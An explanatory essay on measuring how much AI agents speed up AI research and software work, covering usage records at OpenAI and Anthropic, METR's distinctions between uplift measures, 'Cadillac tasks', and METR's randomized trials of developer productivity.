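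Counts of text grow even more. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, measured output tokens, the word fragments that models produce. The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many, but it seems very unlikely that OpenAI's legal staff did 13 times as much legal work.

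### What the agents accomplish

Success rates come closer to a task fraction. For the September study, OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task in researchers' agent sessions would take a person and to judge whether the agent succeeded. The study left out sessions with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

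The November study has figures for tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI gives them as follows.

| Time the task would take a person | Completed in March 2026 | Completed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If researchers delegated 40% of their two-to-four-hour tasks, a success rate of 46% would mean agents completed about 18% of all such tasks unaided. Researchers presumably keep many of the tasks they expect an agent to fail, so the success rate on undelegated tasks would probably be lower.

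The mix of delegated tasks also changed between March and October, so part of the increase may come from better choices about what to delegate. For example, suppose an agent completes 60% of debugging tasks and 10% of design tasks, and people delegate only these two kinds. If debugging rose from 26% to 72% of delegated tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46% with no improvement in the agent. But OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. If the tasks within each time band also became harder, the agents improved by more than the table shows.

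AI agents' success rates vary widely by type of work. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). The average success rate across the two depends mostly on how often researchers request each.

OpenAI's September study also sorted the agents' output tokens by type of work, using Epoch AI's six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use grew in every phase between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January, and technical help and run monitoring have since grown noticeably. High-level planning remains a very small share. Token counts would make planning look small even if agents did much of it, because a decision to drop one experiment and run another takes a sentence, while the code for the new experiment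 may take thousands of lines.

Interviews for the November study give better evidence that people still do most of the planning. Researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas that OpenAI sampled from those behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would last.

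OpenAI also asked 101 people what share of their team they would hypothetically give up in return for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies that six people with agents produce as much as ten without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person. At 5.7 agent workdays per person, those six people would run about 34 agent workdays every day to make up for four missing colleagues, so each agent workday would be worth roughly an eighth of a human one. This is only a rough calculation from a hypothetical question, but it shows that agents' runtime can differ greatly from their perceived usefulness.

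### Experiments and finished models

The November study lists three outputs: lines of code changed, research experiments and an OpenAI version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Researchers produce code and experiments as steps towards a better model, but a company can produce more of both without learning more.

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, but OpenAI's available computing power also grew significantly, so the increase can't all be attributed to agents. The count also doesn't account for the size of experiments. If a researcher used to run one large test and now has an agent run ten small ones, the count rises tenfold, perhaps on the same number of chips.

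An episode in August suggests that OpenAI's researchers wanted to run more experiments than they had chips for. On the 7th, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Researchers shifted about 85% of the freed computing power to other models. If computing power is that scarce and agents write experiments faster, some of the extra experiments will have to wait for chips.

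The capability index is the closest of the three to what a progress multiplier describes, because it measures the models this work produces. Like any capability index, though, it doesn't separate the agents' contribution from that of new staff and chips.

### Work that nobody did before

AI also changes the total amount of work done, which is the denominator when calculating AI's share. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives it as an example of work that would not have happened without Claude.

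Suppose 24 engineers did all their ordinary work by hand that month, for a total of two person-years. Claude's fixes add four person-years, so AI did two thirds of the combined work. The ordinary work still took as long as before, so the task speedup on the old list is 1, whereas the fixed-list formula would give 3 for an AI share of two thirds.

The same thing happens less visibly when people use AI for small extra jobs, such as making another chart or a tool they will use once. OpenAI describes this effect among its customers, who can now fix processes that used to demand too much specialist time. A task list fixed at an earlier date, like Davidson's, would avoid the problem. But usage records cover current work, and Anthropic's sample of 15,000 tasks dates from July 2026, so staff may have taken on some of them only because Claude made them easy.

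The 80% code share has the same weakness. Anthropic's typical engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If 20% of that code came from sources other than Claude, that portion alone would be 1.6 times everything the engineer used to merge. The true portion is smaller, since Claude's share is above 80% and the attribution software misses some of Claude's lines. Still, much of Claude's code must add to what people would have written anyway rather than replace it.

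### Where people's time goes now

Despite these problems, the records leave little doubt that AI now writes most of the code. Anthropic's engineers mainly direct Claude and review its code, and one employee had not written any code for about five months. Staff also correct Claude or take over from it less often than a year ago, including on the most open-ended tasks. The success rate on those tasks, as judged by a Claude model, was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though changes in the workload also affect that figure.

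People at OpenAI also spend less time helping one another with technical problems. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel where the questions have moved. This is some of the best evidence that agents have replaced human work, because it shows people doing less of a job they used to do, but it covers only a small part of the research week.

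Reviewing code, by contrast, now takes more time, and it has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose an engineer used to spend 16 hours a week writing code, four hours reviewing it and 20 hours on other work. Suppose also that AI now writes all the code, and each line takes as long to review as before. If the volume of code stays the same, the engineer saves 16 hours a week. If it doubles, review takes eight hours and the saving falls to 12. At five times the old volume, review takes 20 hours and the engineer saves no time.

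Companies can avoid this by having AI do more of the checking. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site, and missed the rest. Skilled engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer does add protection. Many Anthropic staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good, which might justify lighter review.

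Anthropic already relies on AI for most of its safety monitoring of agents. IT之家 reports that automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and that only the 50 or so highest-priority ones go to a person.

Deciding what to pursue has also become harder to keep up with. Anthropic's staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can follow up. People at both companies still set research priorities and judge results, and faster coding gives them more to choose from and judge.

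## Separating time saved from value gained

Measuring how much time AI saves requires choosing a set of tasks and comparing how long they take with and without AI. The result depends on which tasks are chosen, because AI changes which tasks people do, and many studies don't report which set they used.

In a May 2026 note on task substitution, the shift of working time towards tasks that AI has made cheap, METR distinguishes three measures. Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster people can now do the work they did before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer their present work would take without AI. Value uplift is the gain in the worth of their total output, allowing for the change in tasks. METR argues that, under some simplifying assumptions,

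uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ uplift on new tasks.

The fixed-list formula calculates uplift on old tasks. Asking people how long last week's work would have taken by hand measures uplift on new tasks. Randomized trials can fall in between if developers choose tasks partly with AI in mind, as METR suspects they do in its own trials. Researcher uplift is closest to value uplift, because extra output speeds up research only if it is useful.

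### Documents and pull requests

METR gives the example of a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). Before AI, each takes an hour, and the engineer writes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still spends four hours on each, so writes four documents and eight pull requests.

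The old list now takes six hours instead of eight, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, a gain of 33%. The new list takes eight hours but would have taken 12 without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, a gain of 50%. Value uplift also depends on what the documents and pull requests are worth together. METR takes the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, which gives a balanced mix a higher value. Value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, a gain of 41%.

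The 41% figure lies between the other two for a reason. With AI, the engineer could have kept the old mix and written about 5.3 of each, which would have raised value by 33%. Choosing four documents and eight pull requests makes sense only if they are worth at least as much. Without AI, that work would take 12 hours, but six of each would take just as long and be worth more. The engineer would need only about 11.3 hours without AI to match the value of the eight-hour day with it, so the 12 hours in the new-task calculation overstate the gain.

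Economists meet the same problem when they measure the cost of living. The Russian economist Konüs showed in 1924 that pricing last year's shopping basket at this year's prices overstates the rise in living costs, because people switch to whatever has become relatively cheap. Using this year's basket understates the rise (Diewert, 2021, *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*). In METR's version, the time a task takes plays the role of its price. Diewert adds that if the two results are close, their geometric mean should be a good approximation to the true figure. For the engineer, the geometric mean is √(1.33 × 1.5) = 1.41, which matches the value uplift.

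The three measures of uplift differ more as AI gets faster. In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, while a document still takes an hour either way. Under the same rule for value, the engineer again splits the day evenly between the two tasks, and finishes four documents and 0.8 of a pull request without AI, or four of each with it. Uplift is 67% on old tasks and 200% on new tasks, and value uplift is 124%. But if every pull request needed exactly one document, the engineer would have no reason to change the mix, and all three measures would be equal.

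### When the order fails

Cunningham and Whitfill prove the ordering for someone who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value. They assume that the person knows how much AI speeds up each task, and that doubling every kind of output doubles the total value.

People often fall short of this. METR notes that they act on the speedup they perceive, which may be wrong, and sometimes use AI to learn how it works rather than to save time today. Such effects could push uplift on new tasks below uplift on old ones. Kwa (2026) suspects that AI often makes writing code more fun, so people may do more of it than their research needs. Suppose that, for this reason, the engineer in the first example writes two documents and 12 pull requests. That would have taken 14 hours by hand, so uplift on new tasks is 75%. But the day's value is √(2 × 12) ≈ 4.9, only 22% more than before AI,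 which is less than the 33% uplift on old tasks.

People also may not use the time they save to do more work. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports a near-zero correlation between workers' time savings and their gains in output, because the saved time went mainly to leisure at work and to different tasks. Staff at AI companies may behave differently, but time saved is weak evidence of extra research unless we know what people did with it.

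### Cadillac tasks

METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if people do it only because AI has made it quick and it adds much less value than the time saving suggests. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) compares AI's effect to cutting the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota, rather than making all cars cheaper. Someone who then buys the Cadillac gains something, but less than the full price cut, because they were unwilling to pay the old price.

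Suppose a researcher uses AI to make ten charts a week, each of which takes 12 minutes instead of the five hours it would take by hand. The charts take two hours in total instead of 50. The researcher made none of these charts before AI, which suggests that each is worth less than five hours of other work. Each is presumably worth at least 12 minutes, since the researcher makes them now. The net gain is therefore between zero and 48 hours a week. Kwa uses the lower limit to argue that barely useful code still has some value. Most METR staff get a speedup of less than 25 times on such code, so code that would take an hour to write by hand must be worth at least 2.4 minutes of their core work.

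The upper limit is lower if the task already took fairly little effort and people still didn't do it. Either Cunningham or Whitfill began building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt. Earlier AI tools had reduced the effort, though not by enough to make the apps worth building. The apps would once have taken months and now take minutes, but their value to their maker is modest. Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that such tasks partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times more productive while national productivity grows only modestly.

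Kwa gives examples from METR's own work, including a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and found that they would not otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work. Some of that work was exploratory research, which can be valuable even if nobody would have spent human hours on it. Claude's 800 API fixes were clearly useful too, but it seems wrong to value them at four years of work when Anthropic had not assigned anyone to spend that long on them.

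### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Records of AI use consist entirely of new tasks. Amy Deng of METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. One AI model summarised the sessions but kept the code changes. A second model then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful parts without AI. Deng told the second model to ignore failed and abandoned work, as well as time spent setting up agents.

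Deng measured the time with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message, with each window counted once even if several sessions were running. Dividing the time without AI by the time with AI gives a "time savings factor". The seven people's factors ranged from 2.1 to 11.6, or from about 1.5 to 13 including statistical uncertainty. Windows in which someone read Claude's code without typing were not counted, which probably makes the factors somewhat too high.

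Deng treats each time savings factor as a soft upper bound on a person's uplift, because staff would not have done many of the tasks by hand. One staff member said they would not have done 3.5 of eight pull requests by hand, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. If that work were worth nothing, a time savings factor of 6 would fall to about 3.2. The largest single-session speedup Deng examined was 196-fold, in a session where someone asked Claude to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification. The model estimated that this would take 13 hours by hand, but a person without AI would probably have evaluated only a few of the tools.

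The judging model also tends to overestimate. Deng compared its estimates with 34 made by staff and found that they were usually within a factor of two or three, but the model's were longer in most cases. Specialists can do their usual work faster than the generic engineer assumed in its estimates. When Deng asked several staff members how much Claude Code had sped up their day's tasks, all their answers were below the model's point estimate.

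Most staff also spend part of the day on other work. If someone codes with Claude for four hours at a factor of 4 and spends four hours in meetings, they get through 16 + 4 = 20 hours of work in eight, an uplift of 2.5. The person with the lowest factor used Claude Code for only about 1.3 hours on an active day. If AI didn't help with the rest of an eight-hour day, their uplift was less than 1.2. The bound is "soft" because AI could in principle help even more with work outside Claude Code, though Deng thinks this is unlikely for these seven people.

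The person with the highest factor ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel may make people more productive, but it also makes it easier to take on low-value tasks.

### OpenAI's Codex contributors

Epoch AI adapted Deng's method to finished code. It studied 41 core contributors to Codex's public codebase, within a dataset of 7,524 merged pull requests from April 2025 to June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long each pull request would take an experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch used the middle estimate. It then added up each person's estimated hours for each day they contributed.

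In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of these contributor-days held more than 24 hours of estimated work, which nobody could do by hand in a day. The share was 2.0% a year earlier, but that was only two of the quarter's 101 contributor-days. The third quarter of 2025 is a better starting point because it had 422 contributor-days, and its share was 0.7%.

The trend in the estimates is more informative than their level. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If all the estimates were twice as long as they should be, the 24-hour days would be 12-hour days, which a determined engineer could manage without AI. A constant error would not explain why such days became more common, but task substitution might. Engineers who can make large changes with little effort will make more of them, including some they would have skipped or built more simply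 by hand. Epoch therefore treats its estimates as only an upper bound on time saved.

The study also has no record of how long the contributors worked, so it can't be used to calculate a speedup. About 75% of contributor-days in the last quarter had less than 12 hours of estimated work, and some contributors may have spent most of those days on something else.

### From a task fraction to a productivity gain

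An analyst who knows what share of work AI speeds up, and by how much, can estimate the overall gain. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) did this for the whole US economy in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*. They had Claude estimate how long the work in 100,000 claude.ai conversations would take a professional alone and how long it took with Claude. The average estimated time saving was 80%, which makes the tasks five times faster.

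Tamkin and McCrory matched the conversations to O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. They weighted each task by the occupation's share of national wages and by Claude's estimate of how much of the occupation's working time the task takes. They assumed no gain on tasks that did not appear in the sample. They concluded that if everyone adopted current AI over ten years, US labor productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year.

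METR condenses the calculation to two numbers. People regularly use Claude for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and Claude makes those tasks five times faster, so the gain is

0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.177,

or roughly 17%. The logarithm comes from using Hulten's theorem, a result about small improvements, for a large one. This amounts to assuming that people keep spending 11% of their time on the tasks and therefore do five times as many of them. If they kept to their old list, the gain would be only 1/(0.89 + 0.11/5) − 1, or about 10%. If the 11% were instead a share of working time after AI, uplift on new tasks would be 0.89 + (0.11 × 5) = 1.44, a gain of 44%.

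METR thinks the result is probably too high, although it might look cautious because the 11% is a share of old tasks. Its reason is that an O*NET "task" is a group of tasks, and the fivefold speedup comes only from those that people brought to Claude. One such group covers preparing invoices, reports, memos, letters and other documents. Claude may write a memo from supplied material five times faster than a person, but help little with a report whose author has to phone colleagues for the facts.

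For example, an office worker might spend ten hours of a 40-hour week on such reports before using Claude, and afterwards spend eight hours on reports and two on memos that would have taken ten hours by hand. Documents still take up a quarter of the week and the recorded speedup is 5, so the calculation gives 0.25 × ln 5 ≈ 0.40. But each report takes as long as before, so the only gain is the value of the memos minus the value of the two hours of reports they replaced, which could be almost nothing. Substitution within a group can make the gain in value arbitrarily small, however large the recorded speedup.

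Tamkin and McCrory also acknowledge that people tend to bring Claude the work they expect it to help with most, and that the transcripts omit any checking or rewriting done after the conversation. Anthropic (2026) later revised the estimate of extra growth. Discounting for Claude's failures reduced it from 1.8 to 1.2 percentage points a year, or to 1.0 with data from business customers' software. Without that discount, it was 0.7 to 0.9 if the tasks within a job are hard to substitute for one another (an elasticity of 0.5), and 2.2 to 2.6 if they are easier to substitute (1.5). The revision still uses one speedup for each O*NET task, so it doesn't address substitution within groups. Such substitution could also distort Anthropic's index of its own research work, which has 542 categories.

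### Working time before and after AI

Even without substitution inside groups, an analyst needs to know when the time shares were measured. Cunningham calculates how much output rises when a task takes 10% of someone's time and AI makes it five times faster. The gain depends on the elasticity of substitution between that task and everything else, and on whether the 10% was measured before or after the speedup. The last column of the table applies Cunningham's model to someone who spent 10% of their time on the task before the speedup.

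| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if 10% is the share before AI | Gain if 10% is the share after AI | Share after AI, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 40% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 26% | 5% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 10% |
| 2 | 40% | 8.7% | 36% |

The last column can be used to estimate the elasticity. If a research team spent 10% of its time on a task before AI and now spends 36%, the elasticity is about 2 and the gain in output is about 40%. If the share has fallen to 5%, the elasticity is about 0.5 and the gain is 12%. The estimate requires timesheets from both periods and a speedup that applies to the old tasks as well as the new ones.

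The method also assumes that the elasticity stays constant as the task takes less time, which is not true of Cadillac tasks. Cunningham imagines a technology that cuts the price of gold by 99%. People who used to buy almost no gold might now spend 1% of their income on things made of it, mostly in place of steel and bronze ones. Those things would have cost a whole year's income at the old price, so it looks as if the technology has doubled what people can afford. A small price cut would not have led people to switch to gold, so their response to one would not have predicted the change.

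Cunningham therefore suggests measuring demand for AI at several levels of added time or effort, for example by making people wait or solve puzzles for a few minutes before they can use it for a task. If a researcher stops making a chart when it takes five extra minutes, the chart was worth at most five minutes more than the time it already took.

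## Running randomized trials of AI assistance

Most estimates of time saved depend on someone's guess about how long the work would have taken without AI. A randomized trial replaces this guess with a measurement. Experimenters randomly choose which people may use AI, or which tasks they may use it on. The two groups then differ only in their access to AI and by chance, and chance differences matter less in larger samples.

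Comparisons without random assignment can mislead because people who choose to use AI differ from those who don't. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), social scientists who already used coding agents produced more research than those who did not, and an AI grader gave their work higher marks, but productive researchers may adopt new tools sooner. In March 2026 Anthropic therefore began a trial with researchers who had not adopted coding agents, and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code. Over six months, this group started 14% more empirical projects than a control group but did not submit or post more papers.

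The 14% is the effect of offering people Claude Code, which differs from the effect of using AI. Of those offered it, 42% used AI for data analysis, but so did 35% of the control group. Six months may also be too short for a new project to become a paper.

### Choosing a design

An experimenter can randomize people or tasks. If people are the unit, each participant works with AI on everything or on nothing. That captures how AI changes a whole working week, but some people work much faster than others, and those differences can swamp the effect of AI. Suppose participants' average times have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a natural-log scale, so that someone one standard deviation slower than average takes about 1.65 times as long. With eight people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

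0.5 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.25,

and the 95% confidence interval extends by a factor of about 1.6 in each direction. Narrowing it to a factor of 1.1 would take about 210 people in each group.

Randomizing tasks rather than people requires far fewer participants. Each participant does some tasks with AI and some without, so differences in speed between participants add less noise to the comparison. But one task can affect another. If AI helps a developer on Monday to learn how part of the code works, Tuesday's task without AI also goes faster, and the trial understates AI's benefit.

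Experimenters can set everyone the same task or let participants bring their own. Setting the same task makes results easy to compare because difficulty doesn't vary, but the task has to be one that people can start without knowing the project, and such tasks tend to suit AI. Participants' own tasks are real work, but people may choose them with AI in mind, so the trial may not measure how much AI helps with the tasks they did before they had it.

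Completion time is a good outcome measure if the finished work has to meet the same standard in both conditions. Otherwise, people may finish sooner because they do a worse job. Counting output avoids having to time the work, but the count can rise because people write longer code or divide the same work into smaller pieces. Trials can also give everyone the same number of hours and compare the quality of what they produce.

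The first trials of code assistants reported sizeable gains. Peng and colleagues (2023) asked developers to write a basic web server, and those with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, finished 56% faster. A 2024 trial at Google found a 21% speedup, also on artificial tasks. Cui and colleagues studied developers' ordinary work in three field experiments and found a 26% increase in output, measured in pull requests. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out that a basic web server resembles much of the code in AI's training data, and that the number of pull requests can rise without any increase in productivity. Peng's and Cui's trials also used models weaker than GPT-4.

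### METR's early-2025 trial

Becker and colleagues ran a trial at METR that measured how long real tasks took. They recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and contribute to. Each developer worked in the repository, or codebase, of a project they already knew well and had contributed to for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

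Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, splitting up anything that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on the task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise they could use search engines but not generative AI. They recorded their screens and reported how long they spent on each task, including time on changes that a reviewer requested.

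The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. To estimate AI's effect, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log T = a + b·A + d·log F + e.

T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast of the time it would take without AI. A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and e covers everything else that affected the time. Because the equation uses logarithms, allowing AI multiplies the expected time by exp(b) for tasks with the same forecast. The estimate of b was about 0.17, so tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer.

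Adjusting for the forecasts mattered because the tasks randomly assigned to the AI condition happened to be slightly harder. Developers expected them to take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other tasks. Comparing average times without this adjustment shows a 34% slowdown, part of which comes from the difference in difficulty. The adjustment does not bias the result because developers made their forecasts before the coin flip.

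### Perceived and measured speedup

Neither the developers nor the experts surveyed had expected a slowdown. Becker and colleagues asked the developers before the trial how much AI would help, and afterward how much it had helped. They also collected predictions from 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts. The last column of the table converts each figure to a task speedup.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Task speedup |
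|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured result | +19% | 0.84 |

These figures imply that a task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but the developers believed afterward that it had taken 48. They had barely changed their minds after weeks of using the tools.

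The developers misjudged AI's average effect but ranked the tasks fairly well. The correlations between their forecast and actual times were about 0.6, so they could usually tell a long task from a short one. They also had some idea of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they forecast a time saving of a third or more, and it slowed them down more where they expected less help.

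One possible reason is that people confuse ease with speed. One developer said working with AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers continued to use Cursor. They may have valued easier work even if it did not save time.

The developers' estimate of their speedup was about 1.5 times the measured one (1.25 divided by 0.84). This ratio is not a reliable correction factor for other survey answers about speed, because it comes from 16 people using tools that did not help them on average. People whose tools save them half a day may estimate the gain more accurately. Still, the result shows that experienced users can mistake a slowdown for a speedup, so analysts cannot assume that self-reports are roughly right.

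### Why tasks took longer

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was the developers' expertise. AI slowed them down more on kinds of tasks they had done many times, and they found it most useful on unfamiliar ones. A developer who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes) thought AI had saved three hours.

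The size of the codebases also seemed to matter, because developers reported that AI made stray edits in large files and complicated projects. Developers had unwritten knowledge that took effort to explain to the AI case by case. For example, a developer might know that an odd-looking line had to stay because old data depended on it.

The AI's unreliable output also took up developers' time. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to its code. From screen recordings, Becker and colleagues estimated that developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and another 4% waiting for it. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information than they did when AI was not allowed, but this did not make up for the added work.

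The fifth explanation is overoptimism. Developers were free to ignore AI, so if they had judged its value correctly, having the option should not have slowed them down. They apparently kept using it because they thought it was helping.

The evidence counted against six of the explanations. Cheating was rare, since developers used AI in only three of 54 recordings of tasks where it was forbidden. An unfamiliar editor could not explain the slowdown, because developers who used similar editors in both conditions still took 24% longer with AI. Abandoned tasks could not explain it either, because the slowdown was 21% among developers who finished everything they had agreed to do. Becker and colleagues also tried extreme assumptions about the tasks that nobody had reviewed by the end of the study, and the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

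The evidence for the other ten possible explanations was mixed or too limited. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, so they may have done more within each task, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Inexperience with Cursor may also have contributed, since only 44% of developers had used it before, but the slowdown did not shrink over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer known to have more experience than that appeared to be about 25% faster with AI, which led to speculation that the tool takes a long time to learn. A second developer later told METR they had forgotten to report more than 100 hours of earlier use. Including this developer's tasks reduced the apparent speedup among experienced users to about zero.

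### Objections to the result

Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, objects to calling the study a randomized controlled trial, because all 16 people worked under both conditions and there was no separate control group. The objection is more about terminology than method. The study randomly assigned tasks to the two conditions, so the 110 tasks without AI were the control group.

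Recht's more serious objection is to the error bars. Results from the same person may be correlated, so 246 tasks may provide less information than 246 independent measurements. Becker and colleagues recalculated the interval in several ways that allow for this. Most gave similar results, but resampling first the developers and then their tasks gave a somewhat wider interval. The original interval started at a 2% slowdown, so a wider one could well include zero. But the developers' forecast of a 24% time saving is more than five standard errors from the measured result, so the trial is much stronger evidence against a large speedup for these developers than it is for a slowdown. METR did not draw the 16 people at random from all developers, so none of the intervals describe developers in general.

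A review on the blog Second Thoughts identifies the lack of blinding as the one significant departure from an ideal trial. Developers knew when they could use AI, and there is no placebo for a coding assistant. Some told METR that taking part had led them to use AI more than was productive. But those who described their use as normal had a similar slowdown.

Hourly pay could also have contributed to the slowdown. A commenter on *On METR's AI Coding RCT* argues that it tempted developers to "let the AI cook" and work less efficiently. Developers were paid hourly in both conditions, so pay would explain the slowdown only if it slowed them more when they had AI. That could have happened, since the recordings show somewhat more idle time on AI-allowed tasks, but waiting for the AI took up only 4% of the time. METR avoided paying per task because developers might then have split up their tasks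 or lowered their standards.

The choice of tasks is harder to defend. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant says they held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. They also left out large, open-ended projects that did not fit the format, even though AI might have helped more with those. If others did the same, the trial underestimated AI's benefit across all their work.

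The participant also thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later. METR (2025) similarly worried that readers would take the slowdown as a sign that AI tools were generally useless. Most of the tasks date from February and March 2025, before the release of Claude Opus 4. The 19% figure describes early-2025 tools used by people who knew their code extremely well, so takeoff modelers should not use it for any later date.

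### The late-2025 trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report its results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explain why they don't trust them. Ten developers returned from the first trial, and 47 new developers joined from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. By then, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become common among open-source developers.

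METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), a task speedup of 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61). It estimates that the new developers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more), a speedup of 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18). Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

The change since the first trial is clearer. If we treat the two trials as independent, the results for the early group and the returning developers are about 2.3 standard errors apart, more than chance would usually produce. But only ten of the original 16 developers returned, and they may have submitted different kinds of tasks the second time.

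METR believes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much. The main problem is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. The trial therefore tended to miss the developers who expected the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more willing to decline.

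In a METR survey, 30% to 50% of the developers who did take part said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Withholding a few tasks from a trial can hide most of the speedup from AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to five of them and cuts the other five to half an hour each. With AI, the full list takes 12.5 hours instead of 20, a speedup of 1.6. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining six take 10.5 hours with AI and 12 without. Even a perfectly run trial on those six would measure a speedup of only 1.14.

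Random assignment can't correct this, because developers remove the tasks before they are assigned. Tasks can also drop out after assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the tasks that turn out to be slowest without AI, the remaining times make working without AI look faster than it is.

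Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task took. Suppose a developer spends five minutes giving an agent instructions, works on something else for 50 minutes, and then spends five minutes checking the result. The task took an hour in total but only ten minutes of the developer's time. If it would have taken 90 minutes without the agent, the speedup is either 1.5x or 9x, depending on which time is counted. Developers told METR that such work was hard to time. Some also said that the finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in code quality or the number of tests they wrote.

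METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds on AI's effect. It notes that selection apparently did not affect most developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the missing minority may include the most active users of AI.

### How the effect varied

An outside reanalysis of the data METR published from the second trial gives some idea of how much selection might matter. Across the whole sample, tasks took about 6% less time with AI. The reduction was 12% for tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. The effect also varied between developers, and the one who gained most saved an estimated 25%.

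The reanalysis then assumes that half of all tasks and developers are missing, and that the missing ones resemble those near the upper end of the observed range. Including them raises the estimated time saving from 6% to about 20%, or a speedup of 1.25. The calculation is deliberately biased towards a large effect. For example, the one-hour threshold was chosen after some experimentation to find a cutoff that separated the two groups of tasks more clearly.

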